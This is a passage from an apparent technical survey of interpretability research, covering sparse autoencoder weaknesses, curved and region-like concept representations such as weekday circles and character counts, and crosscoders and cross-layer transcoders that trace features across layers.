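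The researchers confirmed this explanation with artificial activations built from four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder learned all four. When they changed the data so that one feature occurred only together with another, absorption appeared in those two features but did not affect the other two. They also found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model dictionaries they tested, with more of it in larger and sparser ones. Shi and colleagues report a similar pattern in a comparison of seven designs. Increasing the number of latents from about 4,000 to 65,000 improved reconstruction in all seven but increased absorption in six. The exception was a design that nests small dictionaries inside larger ones.

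Looking at a latent's strongest examples won't reveal the gap. Someone using a latent to detect deceptive text could check hundreds of these examples without noticing that the latent never activates on some specific kind of deception.

### Different random seeds

Training starts from random weights, so two runs on the same activations can give different dictionaries. If there is one list to find, the two should mostly agree. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the latents of two such dictionaries one to one, making the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its partner. Only 30 percent of latents were shared between dictionaries of 131,000 latents for a component of Llama 3 8B, and 42 percent between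 dictionaries of 32,000 latents for Pythia 160M, a much smaller model. Across nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35 percent of the latents in a typical one appeared in none of the others.

At least some of the unshared latents are interpretable. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a short description predicted quite accurately when it would be active. Agreement also fell as dictionaries grew, whereas one would hope to see it rise if larger dictionaries were getting closer to the true list.

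Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) got more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents each on GPT-2 and measured how often each latent in one dictionary had a close match in the others. About 52 percent of the latents had a match in at least 95 percent of the other dictionaries, and about 10 percent had one in at most 5 percent. The two studies' percentages aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different models and dictionary sizes, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions.

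Removing some of the stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Descriptions of unstable latents mention word fragments more than three times as often as descriptions of stable ones, which more often concern phrases, grammar or meaning.

Unstable latents rarely reappear individually from one run to the next, but together they occupy much the same part of the activation space each time. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 artificial features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but each latent in the plane had only about a one in four chance of reappearing. The autoencoder found the plane reliably but divided it up differently each time. Unstable latents in real networks could arise in the same way, for example if some features have more than one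 dimension, although the experiment can't show that all unstable latents do.

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of autoencoder. With the original penalty on total size, only 0.3 percent of latents were unstable, but reconstruction was worse. More training lowered the unstable share until it levelled off at about 8 percent.

For comparison, the researchers trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. A much smaller share of latents recurred across runs, yet many latents still had descriptions that predicted their activity well. Agreement between runs is therefore much stronger evidence of something the network has learned than a convincing description alone.

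### What the dictionaries leave out

The usual measure of reconstruction is explained variance, which uses the same formula as the *R*² score for probes. Claude's three dictionaries each explained at least 65 percent of the variance, leaving up to 35 percent unexplained. Gerasimov and colleagues reached 89 percent on GPT-2, a far smaller model.

Part of the remainder probably consists of features that the dictionary is too small to include. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60 percent of them in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept had its own latent depended mainly on how often it came up in the training text. The researchers estimate that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working latents. A concept without its own latent may still be represented in the reconstruction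 by a combination of broader latents.

Variance is also a poor measure of how much something affects the network's behaviour. Shi and colleagues describe a dictionary that devoted 593 latents to the direction with the most variance in a layer. Replacing the activation along that direction with values from other inputs had no effect on the model's behaviour after the first token. A dictionary trained to preserve the model's output devoted only two latents to it. The unexplained third of Claude's activations could therefore affect its behaviour very little or a great deal.

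### Dictionaries that stay close to random

Researchers usually judge dictionaries by a few scores. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a dictionary needs well-learned directions to score well. They trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B. In one version, each latent's direction started out random and could move no more than about 37 degrees from there. The table compares this version with ordinary training. For descriptions and single-latent probes, random guessing would score 0.5.

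| Test | Ordinary training | Directions kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well a description predicts a latent's activity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well the best single latent detects a given concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact while leaving related facts alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The editing test might, for example, replace some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". It succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the city's language.

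These dictionaries could still learn a lot, even though each latent's direction had to stay within 37 degrees of its random start. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in that space typically have a dot product of only about 0.02. A latent that moves 37 degrees towards a real feature ends up with a dot product of about 0.6 with that feature.

When Korznikov and colleagues froze the decoder's directions completely, explained variance dropped to 0.58 and the editing score to around 0.6. But the best single latent still detected concepts as well as the best one in a trained dictionary, scoring 0.70 at one sparsity setting. Although the encoder was still learning in this version, it is evidently easy to find a latent that happens to track a concept when there are 73,728 to choose from.

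Other tests show a clearer difference between learned dictionaries and random ones. Shi and colleagues describe a test on a transformer trained on records of chess games. Its dictionaries scored 0.48 for matching properties of the board, while dictionaries from an untrained transformer scored 0.11. Linear probes reached 0.98, so the dictionaries missed much of the board information in the trained network's activations. In another test, researchers tried to control which of two people GPT-2 names as the recipient in a sentence, and dictionaries with frozen random directions did markedly worse than trained ones.

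Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four kinds of autoencoder explained about 71 percent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. This was a demanding test because, by the *k* log(*m*/*k*) rule and ignoring constant factors, 20 active features out of 3,200 need about 100 dimensions even with the best kind of readout. Still, no one could have told from the explained variance how many features were missing. The researchers present their findings as a criticism of how the field evaluates dictionaries, and leave open whether sparse autoencoders can work.

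### The strong feature hypothesis

The hope of ruling out dangerous behaviour by listing all of a model's features needs much more than useful latents. It depends on what sceptics call the strong feature hypothesis, which combines four claims:

- A network represents at least some of its variables as directions.
- A layer can hold more of these directions than it has dimensions.
- Everything the network does consists of operations on such directions, and anything else in the activations is noise.
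- Each direction has a single meaning, which a person can understand by looking at what activates it.

If all four are true, a large enough dictionary would fully describe what the network represents. Most sceptics accept that some features are directions and find superposition plausible. They object that finding directions is little evidence about whether there is anything else to find, because a sparse autoencoder can only return directions, whatever the network is doing.

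The claim about single meanings is unclear about what counts as one meaning. "Dog" could be a simple concept or a combination of breeds, and "greyhound" could be simpler than "dog". A network could also use variables that correspond to nothing in the text, like the counter a program uses to track how many times it has repeated a step. Such a variable would have a clear role, but nobody would guess it from the sentences that activate it. A larger dictionary doesn't solve this, since one with a latent for every activation in its training data would reconstruct them all perfectly without explaining them.

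The objection to the claim that everything consists of such directions comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can know something without representing it anywhere. A chess program might prefer one move to another because it searched thousands of continuations. The program stores the preference somewhere, but the reason for it is the whole search. A system also can't look up every rule it follows, because something has to apply each rule, and if that always took another stored rule, the chain of rules would never end. Animals often behave as if they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, though surely most of them have no representation of that goal. If a model's deceptiveness were similarly the joint result of many small habits, even a complete list of the model's features might not include deceptiveness.

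A defender can answer much of this by giving up the claim about single meanings. The network's variables may all be directions even if people can't understand some of them. The regress is then no longer a strong objection, because the hypothesis is about the variables that one layer passes to the next, and the weights can operate on these without looking anything up. Similarly, the chess program assigns a number to each position it evaluates, and its search works by comparing those numbers. Splitting, absorption and disagreement between seeds may be faults of the autoencoder. Chanin and colleagues' artificial data had exactly four features, and the autoencoder still got some of them wrong.

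This reply seems right that the dictionaries' failures don't refute a fixed list. But it gives up most of what made the hypothesis attractive for safety. A list of directions that nobody understands is of little use for checking a model, and a goal that exists only in how the variables interact would still not be on it. The reply also makes the hypothesis hard to test. If a true list exists, a good enough method should eventually stop finding new latents as its dictionary grows. In Claude, the largest dictionary still covered rarer concepts than the one before it.

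Steering experiments also can't settle whether activations break down into one fixed list of features. Suppose again that a network represents blue and square along separate directions. One dictionary has a single latent for blue squares, and another has separate latents for "blue" and "square". Turning up the blue-square latent adds the same vector as turning up the other two together, so the model's behaviour changes in the same way. Both dictionaries are useful, and the experiment gives no reason to prefer either. So the Golden Gate latent can be evidence about Claude without showing that Claude has exactly one feature for the bridge.

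How many features a network has therefore depends partly on the dictionary, and whether San Francisco is one concept or eleven may depend on the dictionary's size. But the divisions aren't arbitrary. About half of GPT-2's latents reappeared in nearly every run, which would be very unlikely if all ways of dividing the activations were equally good. The evidence so far fits a network with a core of discrete features and other regions that can be divided in several equally good ways. To find out whether "blue" is one of the discrete features, researchers would have to examine what the later layers do, especially whether they use the same direction for a blue circle as for a blue square.

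## Concepts represented as curves and regions

The days of the week form a cycle, which a single direction can't represent without putting Sunday far from Monday. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues searched the sparse dictionaries of two language models for features with more than one dimension. They grouped latents with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and examined the resulting shapes. In GPT-2, the days, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. Mistral 7B, a larger model, had circles for days and months.

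A circle lies in a plane, but two ordinary features also span a plane. Engels and colleagues therefore count a feature as truly multi-dimensional only if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or parts that are never active together, as dog breeds might. Real features meet this definition only to a degree. In a ranking of 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents by how closely they meet it, the days of the week came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th.

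### Calendar arithmetic

A model can represent concepts in a circle and still do poorly on tasks where the circle could help. GPT-2 represents the months this way, but it answered only 10 of 144 questions like "Four months from January is" correctly, while Llama 3 8B answered 143 correctly.

To find out whether the better models use the circle, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from the activation at the day's token to the point (cos(2π*d*/7), sin(2π*d*/7)), where *d* is the day's number. They then moved the activation to another day's point and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the questions. In early layers, this shifted the model's answers towards those for the other day almost as much as patching the whole activation did.

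Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B adds days and months in ordinary base 10 rather than by turning along the circle. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8, then converts 14 to February. When the researchers patched part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Patching in the other direction made it answer an unrelated sum with 14 (or, oddly, 114). Even when the model had answered the month question wrong, this second patch revealed the correct sum 63 percent of the time.

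In the crucial layer, 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of the total, do most of the adding. Removing them cut accuracy on plain sums from 95 to 24 percent, while removing all the layer's other neurons cut it only to 86 percent. Nearly the same neurons are used for months, days, hours and plain sums, which comes close to meeting the strictest of the four tests, which requires different computations to share one unit. Circles appear here too, but they track the sum's remainder after division by numbers such as 2, 5 and 10, not by 12. So the circle of months represents the input month, and the calculation uses other circles.

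### Seven spokes or a ring

Engels and colleagues also noticed that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday on the circle, and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. The arc between two days may therefore represent the hours between them, but Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Spokes, not a Ring* and found little evidence for it.

Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, where neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases like "very rainy" moved it about as far. When the researchers pushed the activation halfway to the next day in sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", the predicted time changed by about a minute. An equally strong push in a direction that does track the time of day, outside the circle, changed it by one to two hours.

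The arcs don't seem to represent uncertainty either. The phrase "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" moved the activation inwards along the spoke of one of the two days, rather than across the gap between them. In ordinary web text, the activations formed seven clusters after the researchers subtracted the shift that the context caused for all seven days.

When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation steadily around the circle of days in an early layer, the model's later activations and output changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly in between. An earlier experiment had found smooth changes, but it moved the activation close to the output, where little computation remained to sharpen the difference. Gupta and colleagues warn that part of the step pattern comes from the model's scores for the day names, though a weaker version remained without them.

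Days therefore look like seven discrete states arranged on a circle. Their order on the circle still shows which days are neighbours, but the researcher adds the smooth curve through the seven points. One would expect this for days, because there are only seven of them.

### Counting characters in a line

The number of characters since the last line break is a better candidate for a continuous feature. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026, first released in October 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku handles text with a fixed line width. The model receives only tokens, so to predict a line break it has to count the characters, compare the total with the width of earlier lines and determine whether the next word fits.

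The average activations for each count from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 percent of their variance, even though a linear probe can read the count after the second layer with an *R*² of 0.985. If the model used a single direction, the activation for 150 would have to be enormously longer than the one for 1, or neighbouring counts would be too close together to tell apart. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions, whereas a curve can keep the counts distinguishable in only six dimensions.

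The curve also makes it easy to compare the current count with the line width. Some attention heads, the parts of a layer that fetch information from earlier tokens, rotate the curve for the count so that it lines up with a similar curve for the width, with a small offset that makes the match closest when the line is nearly full. Several heads use different offsets, and together they give a precise estimate of the space left.

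A curve like this can have a definite location even though no single neuron or direction holds the feature. Here it lies in a six-dimensional subspace of the residual stream in the early layers. Removing the subspace hurt the model's predictions substantially only where a line break came next. Replacing the count inside it with another changed whether the model broke the line before "aluminum". The computation that builds the curve is more spread out, involving attention heads in two layers. Heads in the first layer each contribute something close to a straight line, these outputs add up to a curve, and heads in the second layer refine it.

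It makes sense to call the character count a continuous feature, at least at the precision the model works with, even though it is a whole number. The model's estimate is typically off by about five characters, and neighbouring counts blend into each other in a way that days don't.

### Why dictionaries cut curves into pieces

The dictionary that Gurnee and colleagues used had ten latents for the character count, each active over part of the range. One responded to counts of about 35 to 55 and another to counts of about 45 to 65.

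The sparsity penalty encourages splitting a curve among many latents. Suppose a feature's values lie on a circle of radius 1. Latents can't be negative, but four of them, pointing in opposite pairs at right angles, can rebuild every point exactly. A point midway between two neighboring latents then has a penalty of 1.41*λ*. With *n* evenly spaced latents, the penalty at a midpoint is *λ*/cos(180°/*n*), which is 1.05*λ* for ten latents and approaches *λ* as *n* grows. Adding latents therefore keeps lowering the penalty at midpoints, but by less each time.

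In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) tested five designs of sparse autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B. Ideally, a small fixed group of latents would span the subspace that contains a curve. The autoencoders instead used many more latents than the subspace had dimensions, with a lot of overlap. Among the latents for calendar years, some tracked the last digit and others tracked the decade.

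To find the whole curve, the researchers suggest looking for groups of latents whose activity is linked, including latents that systematically do not activate together. This method recovered known structures for colours and temperature, and found a new one for how precise a scientific measurement is.

They also report that the model's output changes smoothly when they move an activation along the curves for temperature and colour. This is weaker evidence of continuity than it seems, because the output also changes smoothly between Wednesday and Thursday, which are discrete concepts. Colours and temperatures probably are continuous features, but someone would have to repeat the tests on the weekday circle to be sure.

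### Regions between prototypes

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, make a more general proposal, based on the image transformer DINOv2. They suggest that the activation for a patch of a picture is a sum of several mixtures. One mixture might place the patch among animals, close to a prototypical rabbit, while others place it near brown among colours and near fluffy among textures. In symbols,

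*h* = Σ_g Σⱼ *z*_gj *a*_gj,

where *a*_gj is prototype *j* in group *g*. The weights *z*_gj are never negative and add up to 1 within each active group, and only a few groups are active at once.

On this view, a concept is a region around a prototype, and an activation is a mixture of prototypes. A researcher can strengthen the concept "rabbit" only until the mixture is 100 percent rabbit, whereas a concept represented as a direction has no such limit. Pushing further would take the activation out of the range that the network normally uses. The idea resembles a theory by the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors, in which a natural concept is a convex region, meaning that anything between two members of the concept also belongs to it.

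Attention gives some reason to expect this geometry. Each head outputs a weighted average of vectors from the patches, with weights that add up to 1, and the layer adds the heads' outputs together. Fel and colleagues prove that the result has the proposed form. However, the vectors that a head averages come from the picture being processed, so the proof doesn't show that the same rabbit prototype recurs in every picture, as it must if prototypes are to be concepts.

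The researchers call their experimental results "compatible evidence, not proof". A straight line between two patches' activations soon leaves the region where real activations lie, but a path through neighbouring activations stays close to it. Ten prototypes per picture rebuild the patches about as well as a sparse autoencoder, although the prototypes are fitted to each picture separately.

### Cells in a piecewise-linear network

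Some networks divide their activation space into regions, whether or not those regions match any concept. If neurons replace negative sums with zero, each neuron is either on or off for a given activation, and a boundary separates the two cases. Together, these boundaries divide the space into cells called polytopes. Inside one cell the same neurons are always on, so the later layers apply a single formula, *Ah* + *b*, to every activation *h*, with a fixed matrix *A* and vector *b*. Crossing a boundary switches one neuron on or off and usually changes the formula a little.

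In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) proposed that a feature is a group of neighbouring cells with similar formulas. They were dissatisfied with treating features as directions because lengthening an activation in InceptionV1, without changing its direction, could change the network's answer from a cougar to a cheetah. If direction alone determined the meaning, lengthening the activation should only have strengthened the cougar signal.

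"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" predicted that small regions of activation space would have a single meaning even where a direction has several. Most clusters of nearby activations in InceptionV1 and GPT-2 did have one meaning, and the researchers could find such clusters even when they used only the on-off pattern of the neurons. But the directions they extracted with a standard method also mostly had one meaning, so this result doesn't favour regions over directions.

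As expected, a trained network had more boundaries between pictures of different classes than between pictures of the same class. The difference was small and grew in later layers. This was not true of an untrained network.

Black and colleagues' last prediction was that the network's answer would change where boundaries are dense. This mostly failed when they scaled activations up, because the activations crossed fewer and fewer boundaries while the answer still changed. They acknowledge that cells don't yet offer a way to split a network into parts that people can understand separately. The cells describe the network's computation exactly, but there are far too many of them for each to be a concept.

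### Is the geometry the ontology?

Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, thinks models use shapes such as curves to divide up the world. Its *The World Inside Neural Networks* (2026) calls these shapes the data structures of neural networks. The clearest example is a small model that was trained to predict the next frame of a simulation in which a car drives between two hills, and that represents the car's position along a curve. Moving an activation along the curve moves the car smoothly in the predicted picture, while moving it in a straight line between two positions garbles the picture or makes the car jump.

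Another example is a curve of words that roughly rhyme with "-ore". A sparse dictionary splits this curve into latents with labels like "words beginning with 'Hor'" and "geometry descriptions involving triangle sides". A reader of these labels would be unlikely to guess that the curve represents rhyme.

These examples make a good case that a list of latents can miss the concept that connects them, but they don't establish that every shape a researcher finds is part of the ontology. The car's position varies continuously in the simulation, so points on the curve between two positions represent the positions in between. Points between weekdays apparently don't represent anything, and calendar arithmetic shows that the calculation may not use the shape found in a particular layer.

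Even if every feature is an ordinary direction, the features a model uses need not form a dictionary for its activations. A model might represent a thousand animals in a fifty-dimensional space whose axes are attributes such as size and furriness. Some later computations might read along the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants, while others read size, which the model also uses for houses. The model uses both variables, so both belong to its ontology. But the activation can be written as either the sum of its animal parts or the sum of its attribute parts, so adding all 1,050 together would count everything twice. A dictionary could include all the directions at half strength, but then its latents would no longer have the values that the later computations read.

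Although "elephant" is a bundle of attributes here, treating the attributes as the real units can complicate the description. If a computation reads exactly that bundle, describing it by attributes replaces one simple connection with fifty. Nobody knows how common this arrangement is in real models. If it is common, researchers would do better to work out the computations first and then see which directions they read.

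### When any reading is allowed

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows why researchers can't read activations with just any function, even if concepts can be curves, regions or groups of cells. The paper studies tests that match a network to an algorithm made of concepts, such as one that checks whether *a* equals *b*, checks whether *c* equals *d*, and then compares the two results. A researcher looks for a map that assigns part of the activation to each intermediate result, swaps that part between two inputs, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

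Feucht and colleagues used a test of this kind with linear maps. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, every network matches every algorithm if the map can be any reversible function. Roughly, if each input produces a different activation, the map can identify the input from the activation and carry out the algorithm itself. After a swap, the reverse map can produce an activation that leads to the required output. The test then measures what the map can do and provides no information about the network.

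In practice, too, language models with random weights scored 100 percent with flexible maps on a test of whether they track which person in a sentence receives something. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score. The complexity of the map is therefore somewhat informative, but researchers have no agreed way to weigh it against the score.

A claim that a network uses a concept depends on an assumption about how the network encodes it. The experiments on the weekday circle and the character count assume relatively little, because they intervene in a flat subspace of a few dimensions that contains the curve. Someone who finds a concept in a region of arbitrary shape has to show that the region's boundary comes from the network and not from the method used to read it.

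## Following one concept from layer to layer

Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count involves several layers both because two early layers build it together and because the residual stream then carries it to later ones. A feature that one layer builds and the stream only carries onward has a definite place of origin, even if a probe can read it in twenty layers. But when several layers build a feature jointly, no single layer contains the whole mechanism.

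The two cases can be hard to tell apart. Let *w* be the feature's direction, *h*₀ the starting vector and *u*ₖ whatever layer *k* adds to the stream. After layer 7, the feature's value is

*w*·*h*₇ = *w*·*h*₀ + *w*·*u*₁ + … + *w*·*u*₇.

Suppose layers 5, 6 and 7 contribute 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the other terms are zero. Each of the three layers may detect the concept independently, or layer 5 may detect it alone and layers 6 and 7 may only amplify the result. To find out which, a researcher can cancel layer 5's contribution and run the later layers again. Layers 6 and 7 will still add 0.3 each if they detect the concept independently, but will add nothing if they only amplify layer 5's result.

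Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, explain why several layers of a transformer could plausibly construct a feature together. Layer 6's input is layer 5's input plus whatever layer 5 added, so the two can act almost like halves of one wide layer. In a model with many layers, a single-step computation can therefore be spread across several of them, which they call cross-layer superposition.

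### One dictionary for every layer

Separate sparse autoencoders for each layer are poorly suited to this question, because each one learns its own version of any feature that persists. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that reads and rebuilds several layers with one shared set of latents. A latent's value is

*zᵢ* = max(0, Σₗ *eᵢ*ˡ·*h*ˡ + *bᵢ*),

where *h*ˡ is the activation of layer *l* and *eᵢ*ˡ is the direction along which the crosscoder reads that layer. The same value then helps rebuild every layer:

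*ĥ*ˡ = *c*ˡ + Σᵢ *zᵢdᵢ*ˡ.

Training minimises the reconstruction error summed over all layers, plus the penalty

*λ* Σᵢ *zᵢ* Σₗ ‖*dᵢ*ˡ‖.

The penalty on a latent therefore includes a separate term for each layer it helps reconstruct. The latent has one value per token but a different direction *dᵢ*ˡ in each layer, so a crosscoder can treat directions that are active on the same inputs as one feature, even when they differ between layers.

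Lindsey and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a hypothetical model. Two features are present in five consecutive layers. The model combines them into a new feature in the third and fourth layers, and the new feature is still present in the fifth. Separate dictionaries for each layer need 13 latents, ten for the two original features and three for the new one, with many arrows between them that show only that a feature persists. An ideal crosscoder needs three latents, with two arrows from the original features to the new one.

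### Peaks, long tails and drifting directions

To see what real features do, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream of all the layers of an 18-layer language model. With the same total number of latents, it achieved a clearly lower loss than 18 separate autoencoders, so the layers must have a lot of structure in common. (It also needed about twice as much computation to reach the same loss.)

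The length of *dᵢ*ˡ shows how strongly latent *i* contributes to reconstructing layer *l*. For most latents, this length peaks at one layer and declines on both sides. The decline is sometimes sudden, as one would expect of a local feature, but more often it is gradual, and many latents stay fairly strong across most or all of the model.

The features also had no typical span. The researchers limited each latent to a window of neighbouring layers and widened the window from one layer to all 18. The loss changed steadily as the window widened. If most features had lasted for about five layers, for example, widening the window beyond five should have made little difference.

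A latent's direction also changes substantially from layer to layer, even where the latent remains strong, though its directions in different layers are much more alike than chance would produce. A few latents persist through the whole model while their directions change rapidly. Passive carrying can't explain this, because a vector that stays in the residual stream keeps its direction unless a layer rewrites it.

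A smaller experiment suggests that the rewriting happens in the MLP, the block that contains a layer's neurons. The researchers trained a crosscoder on the input and output of one layer's MLP. The latents fell into three clear groups: some appeared only in the input, some only in the output and some in both. Those in both often had rather different directions in the input and output, so MLPs may change the direction of many features without changing their meaning.

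The latents found only in the output look like features that the MLP has just computed. One responds to words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", and its strongest inputs are latents for particular words of this kind. It is a good candidate for a concept that forms at one layer, although the experiment doesn't rule out that the next layer's MLP computes it again.

Lindsey and colleagues, who describe their results as preliminary, caution that the gradual rise in strength is consistent with cross-layer superposition but could also occur if one layer produced the feature unambiguously and the next amplified it. The lengths can't distinguish these explanations, for the same reason that contributions of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 can't, so one would have to trace the circuit.

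### Eight layers or two

Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, found a further problem with reading spread off the decoder. They define a latent's coherence as the sum of its dependence on each layer divided by its largest dependence on any one of them:

coherence = (*S*₁ + … + *S*_L) / max(*S*₁, …, *S*_L).

For eight layers it ranges from 1 to 8.

| Dependence on the eight layers | Coherence |
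|---|---|
| 0.5 on each | 4 / 0.5 = 8 |
| 0.7 on one, none on the others | 0.7 / 0.7 = 1 |
| 0.7 on each of two, none on the others | 1.4 / 0.7 = 2 |
| 0.7 on one, 0.1 on each of the other seven | 1.4 / 0.7 = 2 |

They measured dependence in two ways. The first uses the decoder lengths ‖*dᵢ*ˡ‖, as earlier work had done. The second removes one layer by setting its activation to zero in the crosscoder's input, then records the fraction by which the latent's value changes. For standard crosscoders trained on eight middle layers of a language model, the average coherence was above 7 by decoder length but only about 2 by removal. As the last two rows of the table show, a score of 2 can mean two equally important layers, or one dominant layer with small contributions from all the others.

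This result corrects how people had read crosscoders, but it is weaker evidence about the language model itself. The researchers removed a layer from the crosscoder's input after the model had run, so whatever that layer had added to the stream was still in the later layers' activations. Suppose the stream carries a feature unchanged through all eight layers. The crosscoder can then detect the feature by reading one layer, but it needs a decoder direction for every layer to reconstruct all eight. Coherence would be near 8 when measured by decoder lengths and near 1 when measured by removing layers. The gap between the two measures is therefore roughly what we would expect if the stream carried features forward unchanged.

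Demou and colleagues attribute the low score to a failure in training and make two changes. They build the directions for all layers from a small set of shared factors, which ties the layers together. During training, they also hide each layer's activation from the encoder 5 percent of the time but require the crosscoder to rebuild all eight layers. A latent that depends on a single layer fails whenever that layer is hidden.

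With both changes, coherence by removal roughly doubled. A language model labeled 3,319 latents in the new dictionary for Gemma 2 2B as having a shared meaning, compared with 405 in the standard one. One latent for US states and cities had a coherence of 6.9, and one for vampires, werewolves and other supernatural beings had 6.7. Latents for digits and closing brackets had 1.0.

Hiding layers rewards the crosscoder for spreading features across layers, so the higher average isn't by itself evidence that the model's own features are spread. In tests on Pythia-410M, coherence rose from about 2 to about 4 as the researchers hid layers more often, up to 10 percent of the time. Without hiding, it stayed between 1.5 and 2.1 even when they cut the crosscoder's size by a factor of eight. The average therefore depends largely on how often the researcher chooses to hide layers.

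Individual latents are more informative. A latent for US states has a coherence of 6.9, which shows that the information is available in most of the eight layers, since no reward could make the latent respond in layers that lack it. But the later layers may have the information only because it was carried forward from an earlier one.

More spread did not make latents better at detecting concepts either. Demou and colleagues chose the best single latent for each of six text classification tasks and scored it from 0 to 100. On Gemma 2 2B, ordinary single-layer autoencoders averaged 64.8 and the standard crosscoder averaged 51.2. Tying the layers together without hiding any raised the average to 81.9, but hiding layers as well lowered it to 73.0. The version with the highest average had latents that still depended on about two layers. Most of these results come from a single training run per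 model, and none covers a model's full depth.

In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) train each layer's dictionary so that its latents predict the next layer's latents. Across eight language models, this produces a closer correspondence between neighbouring layers than seven other methods do. But they warn that the correspondence scores partly measure what they trained the dictionaries to do, and they rely more on experiments that remove latents or use them to steer the model.

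### When a dictionary skips a step

The cross-layer transcoder is a relative of the crosscoder that imitates a model's computation as well as its activations. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer *l* is

*ŷ*ˡ = Σₖ≤ₗ *D*ᵏ⁻ˡ *a*ᵏ,

where *a*ᵏ lists the values of the latents that read at layer *k*, and the matrix *D*ᵏ⁻ˡ holds the directions that these latents write into layer *l*. A chain of layers that keep amplifying one feature can then collapse into a single latent.

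Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer model with such a transcoder. The largest version, with 10 million latents, chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. (They had left out prompts that the model got wrong or found very easy.)

The latents in these transcoders write mostly to later layers. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines two public ones, for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. Latents that don't line up with any neuron generally put over 80 percent of their decoder length into layers after the one they read. A group of latents in late layers that do line up with a neuron puts only about half of its decoder length into subsequent layers.

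*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows that the method can produce such latents even when the network works in separate steps, so they are not necessarily evidence that features are spread over depth. The test network has two layers, with weights set by hand, and four inputs *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* that are each 1 or −1. It computes whether *a* differs from *b* and *c* differs from *d*. Four neurons in the first layer check the two ways in which each pair can differ. One of them computes max(0, *a* − *b* − 1), which is 1 if *a* is 1 and *b* is −1, and 0 otherwise. A neuron in the second layer then computes max(0, *s* − 1), where *s* is the sum of the four results, and this is positive only if both pairs differ.

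The transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer latents was ever active. Four of its first-layer latents responded to the four input combinations for which the answer is yes, and wrote that answer directly to the second layer's output. In the network itself, the second layer needs the first layer's results, and cutting the connection between them breaks the network. Someone who looked only at the transcoder would conclude that the two layers compute the answer in parallel.

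A forum post on the same work traces the shortcut to the sparsity penalty. A crosscoder's penalty depends on the sum of the lengths of a latent's decoder vectors, but the usual cross-layer transcoder's penalty depends on the length of the single vector formed by joining them end to end. If a latent writes equally strongly to 16 layers, the joined vector is only √16 = 4 times as long as for one layer. Extending an already active latent to more layers therefore adds much less to the penalty than activating new latents in those layers.

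Cross-layer transcoders trained on real models show signs of the same shortcut. In one for GPT-2 Small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while transcoders limited to one layer each did not show this imbalance. In the one for Gemma 2 2B, latents in the first two layers accounted for nearly all of the contribution to the model's top answer. This evidence is indirect, since nobody knows the true circuits of these models. The explanation may also be incomplete, because a reader who penalised each layer's length separately in transcoders for Qwen 3 saw little difference in where the active latents were.

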